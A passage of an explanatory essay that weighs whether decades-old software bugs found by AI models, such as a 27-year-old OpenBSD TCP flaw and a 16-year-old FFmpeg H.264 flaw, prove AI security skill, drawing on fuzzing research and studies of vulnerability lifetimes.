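# Long-Dormant Software Bugs as Evidence of AI Security Skill

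## What are long-dormant bugs, and why are they offered as proof of AI skill?

A long-dormant bug is a security flaw that sat in released software for many years before anyone is known to have reported it. Since late 2024, AI developers have announced a series of such flaws that their models found or helped to find, several of them more than twenty years old, and have offered them as evidence of what the models can do. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described some of the flaws the model found as having "survived decades of human review and millions of automated security tests". Such finds are persuasive largely because of the flaws' age. The reasoning is that if so many people and tools missed a flaw for so long, whatever finally found it must be very good at finding flaws.

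### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property, such as keeping a service running or data private. Many bugs, such as a misaligned button, are not vulnerabilities because an attacker gains nothing from them. A publicly known vulnerability usually has a CVE number, which identifies it in a shared public catalogue. For example, CVE-2024-9143 is a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it.

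Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. To fuzz a video player, for instance, a tester generates millions of slightly broken video files and plays them all. The method requires almost no understanding of the program, so it is cheap enough to run for years. Google runs a free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, for important open-source projects (those whose source code anyone may read). In November 2024, it reported that the service had helped maintainers fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years.

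Language models can search for bugs differently from fuzzers. In Anthropic's February 2026 post about Claude Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues write that the model reads and reasons about code much as a human researcher would, working out which input should break a piece of logic and then trying it. Opus 4.6 also had fuzzers among its tools and sometimes used them, so the two methods were not entirely separate.

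Models also report bugs that do not exist. A sanitizer, a tool that detects when a running program reads or writes memory it should not, can help confirm a report. If the model supplies an input that triggers a sanitizer error, the bug is real. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that they sent 112 bugs from Opus 4.6 to the developers of the Firefox browser and that all of them were genuine. A sanitizer cannot determine how much harm an attacker could do with the error.

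The last term is scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up the work and filters its reports. Anthropic's scaffold for these searches is fairly simple. It puts the program in an environment with no internet connection, lets the model run and debug it, assigns many copies of the model to different parts of the code, and uses a final copy to filter out trivial reports. Professional human reviewers then check the most severe findings before the maintainers see them. So "the model found a bug" is shorthand for a result that also depended on a scaffold, a computing budget and human reviewers.

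### A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD

The best-known example is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, a free operating system that often runs firewalls and routers. OpenBSD's developers have a reputation for putting security first. Anthropic says the flaw was 27 years old, the oldest its researchers had found by April 2026.

The flaw was in the code for TCP, the rules by which most computers on the internet exchange data reliably. A sender numbers its data, and the receiver confirms what has arrived so that the sender can resend whatever got lost. Originally, the receiver could only confirm everything up to the first gap. If the third of ten pieces went missing, the sender had to resend the third and everything after it, including pieces that had already arrived. A 1996 extension called selective acknowledgement lets the receiver also confirm data that arrived after a gap, so the sender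 can skip it when resending. OpenBSD adopted the extension in 1998. The sender keeps a list of the remaining gaps, and each new confirmation can shrink a gap, delete it, or add a new one to the end of the list.

Carlini and colleagues trace the crash to two errors in how OpenBSD kept that list. First, when a confirmation arrived, the code checked that the end of the confirmed stretch was plausible but did not check the start. This is normally harmless, because a receiver's claim to have data from before the beginning changes nothing. Second, the code that added a new gap assumed the list still held an entry to attach it to. If one confirmation deleted the only gap and also required a new one, no such entry would exist.

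The programmers had a decent reason to think this was impossible, since both things could happen together only if the start of the confirmed stretch was below one mark and also above a higher one. But TCP's numbers run up to a maximum and then start again, like a car's odometer, so "before" and "after" make sense only for numbers reasonably close to each other. Because the code did not check the start, an attacker could supply a number so far away that the comparisons came out wrong and both conditions counted as true. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then tried to write to a memory address that did not exist.

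In the kernel, an error like that crashes the whole machine rather than a single program. The kernel handles confirmations from whoever is at the other end of a connection, so the attacker could be anywhere on the network. Carlini and colleagues write that an attacker could repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP. They do not suggest that the flaw let anyone read data or take control.

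The patch that OpenBSD (2026) issued on March 25 rejects a confirmation whose start lies too early, and checks that the list still has an entry before attaching another. An old comment next to the faulty line described the last entry as "not NULL", meaning that it existed. In *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site heise, Plura counts three lines of new code and notes that OpenBSD filed the patch as a "reliability fix" two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Plura doubts that the crash ever happened in practice and asks whether the bug was as dramatic as Anthropic made it sound, but still calls it impressive.

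That reaction seems fair. A small repair doesn't mean the bug was easy to find, and neither does the fact that each error is easy to see once someone has pointed it out. The hard part was noticing that a harmless omission in one place made an otherwise impossible case possible in another.

### The announcements from 2024 to 2026

OpenBSD's bug belongs to a series. These are the main announcements, with ages where the sources give them:

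- Late 2024: Google Project Zero (2024) reported the first real-world vulnerability from its AI agent Big Sleep, in the database engine SQLite.
- November 2024: Google announced 26 vulnerabilities from AI-written fuzzing code, among them an OpenSSL flaw that had probably existed for two decades.
- February 5, 2026: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with more than 500 new zero-days to its name, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026).
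- March 6, 2026: Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, reported 22 Firefox vulnerabilities from two weeks of work with Opus 4.6.
- April 7, 2026: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with the OpenBSD bug and a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg.
- June 22, 2026: OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced flaws in major browsers and operating systems; SiliconANGLE (2026) listed a 23-year-old one in OpenBSD's kernel.
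- October 21, 2026: OpenAI publicised its model's part in finding one of two critical, decades-old flaws in the web language PHP, as Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reported.
- October 29, 2026: The IT Nerd (2026), in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software*, carried a report of four flaws, between 14.5 and 31.5 years old, in control software for scientific facilities.
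- November 30, 2026: Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) described a flaw that Google's models had found months earlier, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

If the ages given for the EPICS bugs are correct, 27 years is no longer the record, but those ages come from a security vendor's comment to a blog, which is weak evidence. By October, Anthropic was also offering a successor to Mythos Preview, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks.

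The series also includes very different uses of AI. For OpenSSL, a language model wrote the small programs that connect a fuzzer to the code, and ordinary fuzzing then found the bug. For the server firmware, Anthropic's model worked from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools to guide it. Sabin says the PHP researchers found their two flaws "partly" with a model. The model did a different share of the work in each case and deserves credit accordingly, though "AI found a decades-old bug" is true enough of them all.

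### Why developers turned from benchmarks to real bugs

Developers also measured security skill with benchmarks, and they still do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. In security, the tasks typically come from vulnerabilities that people have already found and fixed, and the model has to find or reproduce them.

By 2026 some of these tests no longer separated the best models well. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview nearly saturated the benchmarks Anthropic had relied on. In June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, OpenAI's specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on the benchmark CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the general-purpose GPT-5.5. Such small differences are weak evidence of which model would do better on unfamiliar code. Some benchmarks were still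 difficult, however, and GPT-5.5-Cyber scored only 39.5% on one of them, ExploitGym.

The other worry was that a model might be relying on memory. Once a vulnerability is public, people write about it, and their writing can end up in a model's training data. Anthropic's researchers saw signs of this when Mythos Preview, asked to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, referred in a few cases to attack walkthroughs that others had published. A good score on known flaws therefore reflects both skill and recall, in proportions that are hard to determine.

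Zero-days seem to avoid both problems. Large programs contain an unknown but apparently high number of them, so there is no obvious top score, and a model can't have memorized a description of a flaw that nobody has described. Carlini and colleagues add that finding real flaws has a practical benefit because maintainers can fix them, whereas finding flaws in a benchmark helps nobody.

A test made of undiscovered bugs is normally hard to grade because it has no answer key, but a sanitizer can confirm memory errors without one. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason for concentrating on memory errors. They also mention that operating systems and browsers use programming languages in which these errors are common, and that their own team has long experience with them. Their remaining reason concerns how hard the surviving bugs are to find, and much of the case for long-dormant bugs as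 evidence depends on it.

### The inference, step by step

With the pieces in order, the argument from an old bug to a skilled model goes like this:

1. People and tools have examined this code heavily, so the easy bugs are gone.
2. This bug was still there, so it was hard to find.
3. Nobody knew of the bug, so the model did not recall it.
4. The model therefore has a skill that earlier tools and people lacked.

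Anthropic has stated two of the premises. Carlini and colleagues write that what remains in frequently audited code is "almost by definition, the kind of bug that is challenging to find". On whether a model might only be recalling a bug, they write that "a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine". They also come close to stating the conclusion when they say that a flaw every fuzzer and reviewer had missed "points to the qualitative difference that advanced language models provide". Journalists have gone at least as far. Sabin wrote that the PHP bugs prove AI can uncover "critical flaws humans missed for decades".

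The claim that the easy bugs are gone depends on how closely people had examined the particular code where a bug was found. OpenBSD's reputation belongs to the system as a whole, but the flaw was in one small part of it, which may not have been examined closely. Not all such code will have been. The Hacker News reports that the package with the firmware flaw had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023. The fact that fuzzers missed a bug may also prove little, because they may never have had a realistic chance of triggering it.

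A bug's long survival doesn't by itself show that it was hard to find. The chance that someone finds it in a given year depends on how many people are looking as well as on how hard it is to see, and a long life shows only that this chance was low. A more direct check of difficulty is whether weaker models can find the same bugs.

The premise about recall depends on the term "zero-day", which Anthropic defines in two ways. In the passage about genuine discovery, zero-days are bugs "not previously known to exist". Elsewhere Anthropic uses the more usual definition, flaws unknown to the software's developers. Only the first definition rules out recall. Even if the developers don't know about a flaw, someone else may have described it publicly. They may also have described nearly the same flaw in a related program, which matters for a FreeBSD bug in the April announcement. Calling that bug a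 zero-day does not establish whether the model could have known the answer from its training data.

Even if all of this holds for the OpenBSD bug, one hard find is a single success. Skill depends on how often a model succeeds, on which tasks, and with how many failed attempts and false alarms. It therefore matters how the announced bugs differ from everything else the search produced. Their severity matters too, since the OpenBSD flaw crashes a machine while the PHP flaws let an attacker take over a web server. Finding flaws is also only one part of security work. In Anthropic's own evaluations, Opus 4.6, the model with more than 500 finds, had a success rate near zero when it had to write working attacks unaided, which is a good reason to ask which tests measure the skill better.

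## What does it prove that fuzzers missed a bug?

The case for AI skill starts from the claim that the easy bugs in heavily tested code are gone. Much of that testing is fuzzing, which Anthropic cited when it announced the 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. According to Anthropic, automated tools had hit the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. That count may overstate how thoroughly the tools tested for the bug, because the way fuzzers search means they can run a faulty line millions of times with almost no chance of triggering the fault.

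### How a fuzzer searches

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided. They record which parts of the program each input runs, and they use that record to decide what to try next. Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set out the procedure roughly like this:

1. A tester supplies some sample inputs, such as small video files, and the fuzzer records which code they run.
2. The fuzzer picks one of its inputs and changes it at random, for example by flipping a bit.
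3. It runs the program on the changed input.
4. If the program crashes or a sanitizer detects an error, the fuzzer reports a bug and saves the input.
5. If nothing went wrong but the input ran some new code, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it discards the input.
6. It returns to step 2 until the time runs out.

Step 5 makes the method far better than blind guessing. Suppose a program makes three checks on a file, one after another, and a random change passes each check one time in a thousand. Passing all three by chance would take about a billion tries. A fuzzer that keeps each input that passes another check might need only a few thousand. This works only if progress shows up as newly executed code. If a bug depends on some number getting very large while the same code runs repeatedly, the fuzzer cannot detect that it is getting closer.

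Fuzzing finds many bugs quickly. Ding and Le Goues analysed 23,907 bugs that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found in 316 projects, and the median time to detect a newly introduced bug was five days. That figure excludes every bug that fuzzing never found. Detection times also varied a lot, and bugs that make a program run for too long took a median of 32 days. Ding and Le Goues suggest this is because coverage measures often ignore how many times a loop repeats, which matters for FFmpeg too.

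### What the harness leaves out

A fuzzer only produces strings of bytes. A small program called a fuzz harness turns those bytes into input the software accepts and passes it to particular functions. If no harness reaches a function, the fuzzer will never test it, however long it runs.

Harnesses can also become less effective as the software around them changes. In *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2026) tracked 342 OSS-Fuzz projects through 9,609 harness versions. To their surprise, coverage fell only slightly on average when nobody updated a harness. But about 5% of fuzz targets, the individual entry points into a program, lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. Harness updates also tended to bring a burst of newly found bugs, even relative to the amount of code that had changed. Some of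 those bugs had presumably already existed in code the old harness couldn't reach.

Fuzzing of the data-transfer tool curl was ineffective for about a year from the end of 2022, because OpenSSL, a library curl depends on, no longer built correctly in the fuzzing setup. The problem was easy to miss because some of curl's fuzz targets still worked, so the process kept running. In 2023, it would have been accurate but misleading to say that curl was under continuous fuzzing.

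Google Project Zero checked for this kind of gap after its AI agent Big Sleep found a bug in the database engine SQLite. The bug was new rather than long-dormant, but the same check could be applied to any claim that fuzzers missed a bug. The team found that the OSS-Fuzz harness left out the SQLite extension that contained the bug, and that a second harness used an older copy of the function without the flaw, so neither could have found it. The team then fuzzed a suitable version of the program for 150 CPU-hours and still didn't find the bug. Adding the relevant keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary didn't help either. The fuzzer seemed to find the bug quickly only if it started from an input very close to the one that caused the crash.

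So the fuzzer missed the bug both because of the harness and because the bug was hard for it to find. The team added that the fuzzer, AFL, is poorly suited to a text language like SQL, since most random changes to a query make it invalid. They thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as their agent. Models have improved enormously since then, in 2024, but a miss by one fuzzer still doesn't show that a better-suited one would have missed the bug too.

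### Why more fuzzing finds less and less

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) gives good reason to doubt that a bug which survived ten years of fuzzing must be much harder to trigger than one which survived five, even if the harness reaches the right code. Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, for a total of more than four years of processor time, and measured how the number of bugs found and the amount of code covered grew with computing power.

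With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same known bugs in half the time. On one set of test programs, 512 machines would cut the job from five hours and forty minutes to under a minute. But each additional new bug requires exponentially more machines. To find one more bug in the same 24 hours, a tester might have to double the number of machines, then double it again for the bug after that.

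Böhme and Falk simulated some of these machines by running ordinary fuzzing campaigns and rescaling time, so that an hour on one machine counted as half an hour on two. This ignores the work of coordinating machines, so the resources needed in practice would be even greater. The result for distinct vulnerabilities comes from only 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, though code coverage generally followed a similar or worse pattern on the other programs.

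If each input has a probability p of triggering a certain bug, the chance that n inputs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected number of bugs found is therefore the sum of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ over all the bugs. A bug tends to turn up after about 1/p inputs. For example, if three bugs have probabilities of one in a million, one in a billion and one in a trillion, a fuzzer that has tried a few billion inputs has probably found the first two, and could quickly find the first again. Finding the third would take hundreds of times as many inputs as it has already tried.

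Böhme and Falk give a hypothetical example of the scale involved. Google's 25,000 fuzzing machines have stopped finding bugs, so Google uses 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five new critical bugs. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzing setup and 250 million machines would find at most about five others.

Years of fuzzing are therefore worth less as evidence than they seem. If the code, the harness and the computing power stay the same, going from eight years to sixteen only doubles the number of inputs, and should turn up about as many new bugs as going from one year to two. (For FFmpeg, OSS-Fuzz can't account for all sixteen years anyway, since Google started the service in 2016.)

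Testers can estimate how close they are to saturation, the point at which more fuzzing of the same kind finds almost nothing new. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecology. When ecologists sample insects in a rainforest and many of the species turn up only once, the forest probably holds many more species that they haven't caught. If nearly every species has turned up dozens of times, the next insect will probably be a familiar one. In fuzzing, the insects are inputs and the species are program behaviours, such as a particular path through the code, with or without a crash. The Good–Turing estimate is then

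U = f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, n is the number of inputs tried, and U is the estimated chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour.

For example, suppose a fuzzer has tried a billion inputs and seen 20 behaviours exactly once. Then U is 20 divided by a billion, or 2 in 100 million. The tester should expect the next new behaviour after about 50 million more inputs, or about 14 hours at a thousand inputs a second. Most new behaviours are harmless, so U is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability.

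Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had reached 447 paths exactly once, which puts U at about 7 in a million. Twelve hours later, U had fallen to less than one in a million. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths and no crashes.

Böhme notes that these statistics hold only for the inputs this fuzzer can generate, so the search may be less complete than it looks. If a bug lies in code that the harness never calls, the fuzzer has no chance of finding it, and U can fall towards zero while the bug remains. U is also a poor guide to how many bugs remain, because it measures the share of inputs that would reveal something new. A thousand undiscovered bugs that each need one input in a quadrillion would together add only one in a trillion to U. Coverage-guided fuzzers also don't sample in the steady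 way the formula assumes. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) mentions later work by Böhme and others, which found that existing estimates significantly understate the remaining risk.

Shirai and colleagues measured how discovery slows down in real projects, using about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects on OSS-Fuzz. In the first session, fuzzing found a bug in almost 36% of projects. By the 26th session the figure had dropped below 5%, and after that it settled around a median of 2.19%. It rarely fell to zero, probably in part because the software kept changing. Code coverage was unchanged in about 21% of sessions that found a bug, compared with 61% of sessions that found nothing. Many of the bugs found in later sessions are probably in new code, or in code the fuzzer has only just reached. Another day of the same testing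 adds little to the chance of finding an old bug in code that hasn't changed.

### Bugs that survived in long-fuzzed projects

Many projects never get near saturation. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, which the security researcher Morales wrote in December 2025, describes three such projects that had been on OSS-Fuzz for years.

GStreamer, which handles media files on many Linux desktops, had been fuzzed for seven years when Morales found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. This is weak evidence of the limits of fuzzing, because GStreamer's two active fuzzers together ran only about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL has 139 fuzzers, and the compression library bzip2 has 93% coverage.

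The PDF library Poppler was tested more thoroughly, with 16 fuzzers and code coverage of about 60%. But Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler, also relies on a library called DjVuLibre for an older document format, and the OSS-Fuzz setup didn't include that library. Morales found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, and a colleague showed that an attacker could use it to take over a computer if the user opened a malicious file.

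More than three years of fuzzing had found several vulnerabilities in the third project, the image-metadata library Exiv2, but researchers reported at least two more in 2025. According to Morales, fuzzing missed these because testers concentrate on the code that reads files, where an attack is most obvious, and neglect the code that writes them.

More coverage would have helped in all three cases, but even full coverage isn't enough. Morales gives the example of a small web-server function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without finding anything wrong. The function divides by a number that becomes zero when one field of the request is exactly 4,312. Anyone who reads it and wonders whether the divisor can be zero will spot the problem. Other bugs need larger inputs or longer runs than fuzzers usually allow. One flaw in the library libxml2 requires more than two gigabytes of input, while AFL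 limits inputs to one megabyte. A flaw in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger, but fuzzers typically give each run a few milliseconds.

Fuzzing thus removes the bugs that random changes can easily trigger, so those that remain in a well-fuzzed program are bound to be hard for fuzzers to find. They are not necessarily hard to find by reading the code, as the web-server function shows.

### The FFmpeg bug

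FFmpeg's 16-year-old bug survived fuzzing for a different reason than GStreamer's did. Ding and Le Goues count FFmpeg among the projects in which OSS-Fuzz had found more than 200 bugs by late 2020, so fuzzing clearly worked on large parts of it.

The bug was in FFmpeg's code for H.264, a very common video format. An H.264 frame consists of small square blocks of pixels, grouped into numbered slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table with the slice number for each block position.

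Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers up to 65,535. The slice counter has 32 bits and no enforced limit. Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535 as a marker for "no slice here yet". Real videos use only a few slices per frame, so none of their slices has that number. But if someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535, because the count starts at zero. At the edge of the picture, that slice's number matches the marker, so FFmpeg treats a neighbour that doesn't exist as real. It then writes outside the memory it should be using and crashes.

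Carlini and colleagues trace the marker to 2003 and say a 2010 rewrite turned it into a vulnerability. They don't consider it critical. An attacker could write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and they think a working attack would be difficult.

A fuzzer would struggle to find this bug. A frame with 200 slices and one with 60,000 probably run much the same code, so the fuzzer would be unlikely to keep the second and build on it. The file also has to be large. At ten bytes per slice, the frame would take up more than 650 kilobytes, and random changes would have to produce nearly all of it correctly.

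Even if each of the five million hits was a separate, independent attempt, that many misses in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of triggering the bug was below about 1 in 1.7 million per attempt. It could have been one in a trillion. Five million attempts is also not a lot, since one fuzzer makes that many inputs in about an hour at the speed of the libjpeg-turbo campaign. The number of real attempts may be smaller, because processing a single video can run the same line thousands of times. A high-definition frame has about 8,000 blocks, so a line that runs once per block would reach five million hits in about 600 frames.

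Anthropic's researchers take the bug as a sign that language models can do something fuzzers can't, and there are good reasons to agree. A reader can suspect a problem without producing 65,536 slices, just by noticing that the counter can outgrow the table and reach the marker's value on the way. Nobody pointed Mythos Preview to that table, so part of the difficulty was picking out one bad assumption from a great many harmless ones. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and also found bugs in the code for other video formats.

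The same facts also support a less flattering reading. A counter that outgrows its storage is a textbook mistake, and so is a marker that can also be a genuine value. Someone who checked this table for those mistakes might have found the bug fairly quickly. Fuzzers missed it because triggering it takes a huge number of slices, but a reader can think about 65,536 slices about as easily as six. A bug can be nearly impossible for a fuzzer to find because the triggering inputs are rare, yet only moderately hard for a reader if the mistake is familiar and there is little code to keep in mind.

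The fuzzing record isn't enough to tell which of these readings is right. It supports the claim that models can find bugs that fuzzers would almost never hit, an ability that is valuable to anyone who defends software. It doesn't show that a competent human reviewer or an older model would have missed those bugs.

Fuzzing can find some of the bugs the model has found. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, a vulnerability report that credits Mythos Preview, describes a different FFmpeg bug, in an audio decoder. Fuzzing the decoder through a harness triggered the crash, and three separate fuzzing runs reproduced it.

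FFmpeg evidently had plenty of bugs left. AISLE, a company that sells AI security analysis, has since reported 21 security issues in it, six of which received CVE numbers. Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that modern software has an essentially unlimited supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities. The argument draws on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that no general procedure can decide every interesting question about what programs do. It follows that no general procedure can list all of a program's vulnerabilities. The theorem doesn't determine how hard any particular vulnerability is to find, so the FFmpeg bug may still have been difficult. But if Spring is right, the existence of one more bug in a heavily tested program shouldn't be surprising.

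### The OpenSSL bug

CVE-2024-9143, the OpenSSL flaw in Google's November 2024 announcement, had also survived years of fuzzing, but for a different reason. As far as Google could tell, no existing human-written harness could have exposed it. A language model wrote a new harness, and an ordinary fuzzer then found the bug by random search.

The model drafted each harness, fixed the errors that stopped it from compiling, ran it, and corrected obvious mistakes. It then helped sort through the crashes that longer fuzzing produced. Across 272 projects, this work brought more than 370,000 additional lines of code under test. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The work found 26 vulnerabilities in projects that already had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing behind them. One was in cJSON, in a function that a human-written harness already tested. Google explains that different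 settings can make the same code behave differently, so a second harness can expose bugs that the first one can't.

If Google is right about the old harnesses, the earlier fuzzing could not have found the OpenSSL bug, so its failure doesn't show how hard the bug was to find. Once a suitable harness existed, random search was enough. The model deserves credit for useful programming work that people had left undone, on a scale that few would want to take on by hand. But it didn't have to understand the flaw or even suspect that one existed.

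OpenSSL (2024) rated the flaw's severity as low. It affects some low-level encryption functions when a program gives them invalid values for an unusual type of elliptic curve. This could crash the program, and the developers couldn't easily rule out that an attacker might run code. However, the protocols they knew of either don't accept custom curves or encode them in a way that can't express the invalid values. They thought it unlikely that any vulnerable application existed, and didn't issue a new release just for the fix. The low risk may be part of the reason nobody had written the harness to test those functions with such values, and so part of the reason the bug lasted two decades.

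## What does the age of a bug say about how hard it was to find?

Twenty-seven years is a very long time for a vulnerability to survive, even in OpenBSD. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues collected 263 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD between 1998 and 2020. Half lasted less than 16 months, and 90% less than 7.3 years. A bug that lasted 27 years may have been exceptionally hard to find, but bugs also last a long time when hardly anyone looks for them.

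### How long vulnerabilities usually last

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated lifetimes for more than 5,400 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The average was about 4.1 years and the median just under three. The average varied a lot by project: about two years for the browser Chromium, three for FFmpeg, seven for OpenSSL and nearly nine for the network-analysis tool tcpdump.

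Bugs had longer lifetimes in older code, partly because a bug can't be older than the code it is in. If nobody has touched a file since 1998, every bug in it dates from 1998 or earlier. Old code is also common. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter found that at least 61% of the lines in a 2005 version of OpenBSD had not changed in seven and a half years. Anyone who searches code like that will find old bugs, whether or not they are hard to see.

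The most recent figures come from Qu (2026), *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, which analysed 125,183 Linux kernel bugs and found an average lifetime of 2.1 years. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* gives a median of 0.7 years, with 86.5% of bugs found within five years. These are bugs of all kinds, and many are not vulnerabilities, as It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* points out. The oldest, a buffer overflow in networking code, lasted 20.7 years, but Qu's records go back only about 20 years, so they could not have included a much older one.

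These studies also count only bugs that somebody has found. The flaw Mythos Preview found was in OpenBSD for nearly the whole period Shi and colleagues studied, but they couldn't count it because nobody had reported it. The true share of very old bugs must therefore be higher than the published figures, though nobody knows by how much.

### When does a bug's life begin?

A bug can have more than one reasonable age, depending on which code change is counted as its start. FFmpeg's bug is 16 years old counting from the 2010 rewrite that made it a vulnerability, and about 23 counting from the 2003 marker. Anthropic counted from 2010, which makes the find sound less impressive.

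Shi and colleagues found that a bug's age is often ambiguous. They traced the lines each patch changed back to the releases that introduced them. The earliest and latest of these releases were the same for only 38% of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities and 44% of the Firefox ones. In one case, OpenBSD's developers fixed a flaw in November 2017 by deleting a 64-line function. In that function, 63 lines dated from that August and one from a release about eight and a half years earlier. The flaw was therefore either a few months old or more than eight years old, depending on which line introduced it.

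The lifetimes at the start of this section use the latest candidate date, so they are low estimates. Ozment and Schechter read old versions of the code by hand and, when in doubt, chose the earliest possible date. They report a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for vulnerabilities that were already in OpenBSD in May 1998. The different dating rule probably explains some of the gap between the two studies, though they also covered different bugs.

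Some bugs don't have a single starting date. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a Linux flaw that appeared in 2015, disappeared in a code cleanup about a year later, and returned six months after that. They measure its age from 2015. For most bugs, their method averages several possible dates. The errors largely cancel out over hundreds of bugs, but the estimate for any single bug can easily be off by two or three years.

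### Old bugs that people found without AI

People were finding very old vulnerabilities long before language models could help. In 2014, Stéphane Chazelas found Shellshock, a flaw in the command-line program Bash that let attackers run their own commands on many web servers. It was about 25 years old, only slightly younger than the OpenBSD bug. In 2021, the security company Qualys announced a flaw in the Linux program sudo that was about nine and a half years old. In 2022, it announced PwnKit, which was more than twelve years old. Both flaws let an ordinary user take full control of a machine.

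Humans can therefore find decades-old bugs, but these cases don't show that it is easy. Bash was on a huge number of computers, and a flaw like Shellshock would have been valuable to any attacker, yet apparently no one reported it for 25 years.

Alexopoulos and colleagues list four more Linux vulnerabilities, with CVE numbers from 2019, that each lasted more than 13 years. The fuzzer syzkaller found two of them, both in the code for USB devices. The researcher Andrey Konovalov reported a batch of Linux USB flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, after the USB fuzzing project resumed. It seems likely that these two bugs lasted so long largely because there was no good tool for testing USB code, and that their age made little difference once somebody built one.

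### Do the remaining bugs get harder to find?

If people find the easy bugs first, discoveries should slow as a program ages. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for this slowdown in a public vulnerability database. One test followed four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, from their release. Another grouped vulnerabilities by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000. Only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery in any given piece of software over long periods.

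Ozment and Schechter doubted the data because the database often omitted older versions of a program that had the same flaw, which made bugs look younger than they were. They chose OpenBSD for its reputation for careful development. If discoveries of flaws weren't slowing down there, they presumably weren't slowing down in less careful projects either.

Between May 1998 and November 2005, people reported 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, and 87 of those had been there from the start. Reports of these original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model put the share that people had found by the end at about 68%. (This assumes that there is a fixed total to find, which Spring would dispute.)

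Discoveries slowed down, but that doesn't mean the remaining bugs were harder to find. If 100 bugs are all equally easy to find and people have already found half of them, the next search will find fewer because fewer are left. The shape of the decline is better evidence. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models on the OpenBSD data, and only one passed their tests. The models in which every bug has the same chance of discovery did not fit. In the one that passed, each discovery reduces the rate of future discoveries by less than the one before, as you would expect if people found the easiest bugs first.

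A gradual loss of interest in looking for bugs could produce a similar curve. Ozment and Schechter say they could not correct for this, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people were looking, for how long, or how skilled they were. Rescorla had the same problem. The only available measure of effort was the number of bugs found, which the study was trying to explain.

### What 27 years of survival implies

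How much a bug's age reveals depends on how much bugs differ in their discovery rate, the chance per year that somebody finds a given bug. Suppose first that every bug has the same rate and that the rate never changes. In Rescorla's version of this model, the chance that somebody finds a bug within the next Δt months is

p = 1 − e^(−Δt/θ)

where θ is the average lifetime. Rescorla's fit to the full data set gave θ = 48.6 months, which makes the chance of discovery in the next year about 22%. The bug's age doesn't appear in the formula. A new bug and a 27-year-old one both have a 22% chance, just as an old radioactive atom is no more or less likely to decay than a new one. In this case, the old bug has simply been lucky, and its age says nothing about its difficulty.

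If rates differ between bugs, people tend to find the ones with high rates early, so the bugs that remain after many years mostly have low rates. For example, suppose the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape 1 and a rate parameter of 4 years. Many bugs then have low rates, a few have high ones, and the average is 1/4 per year.

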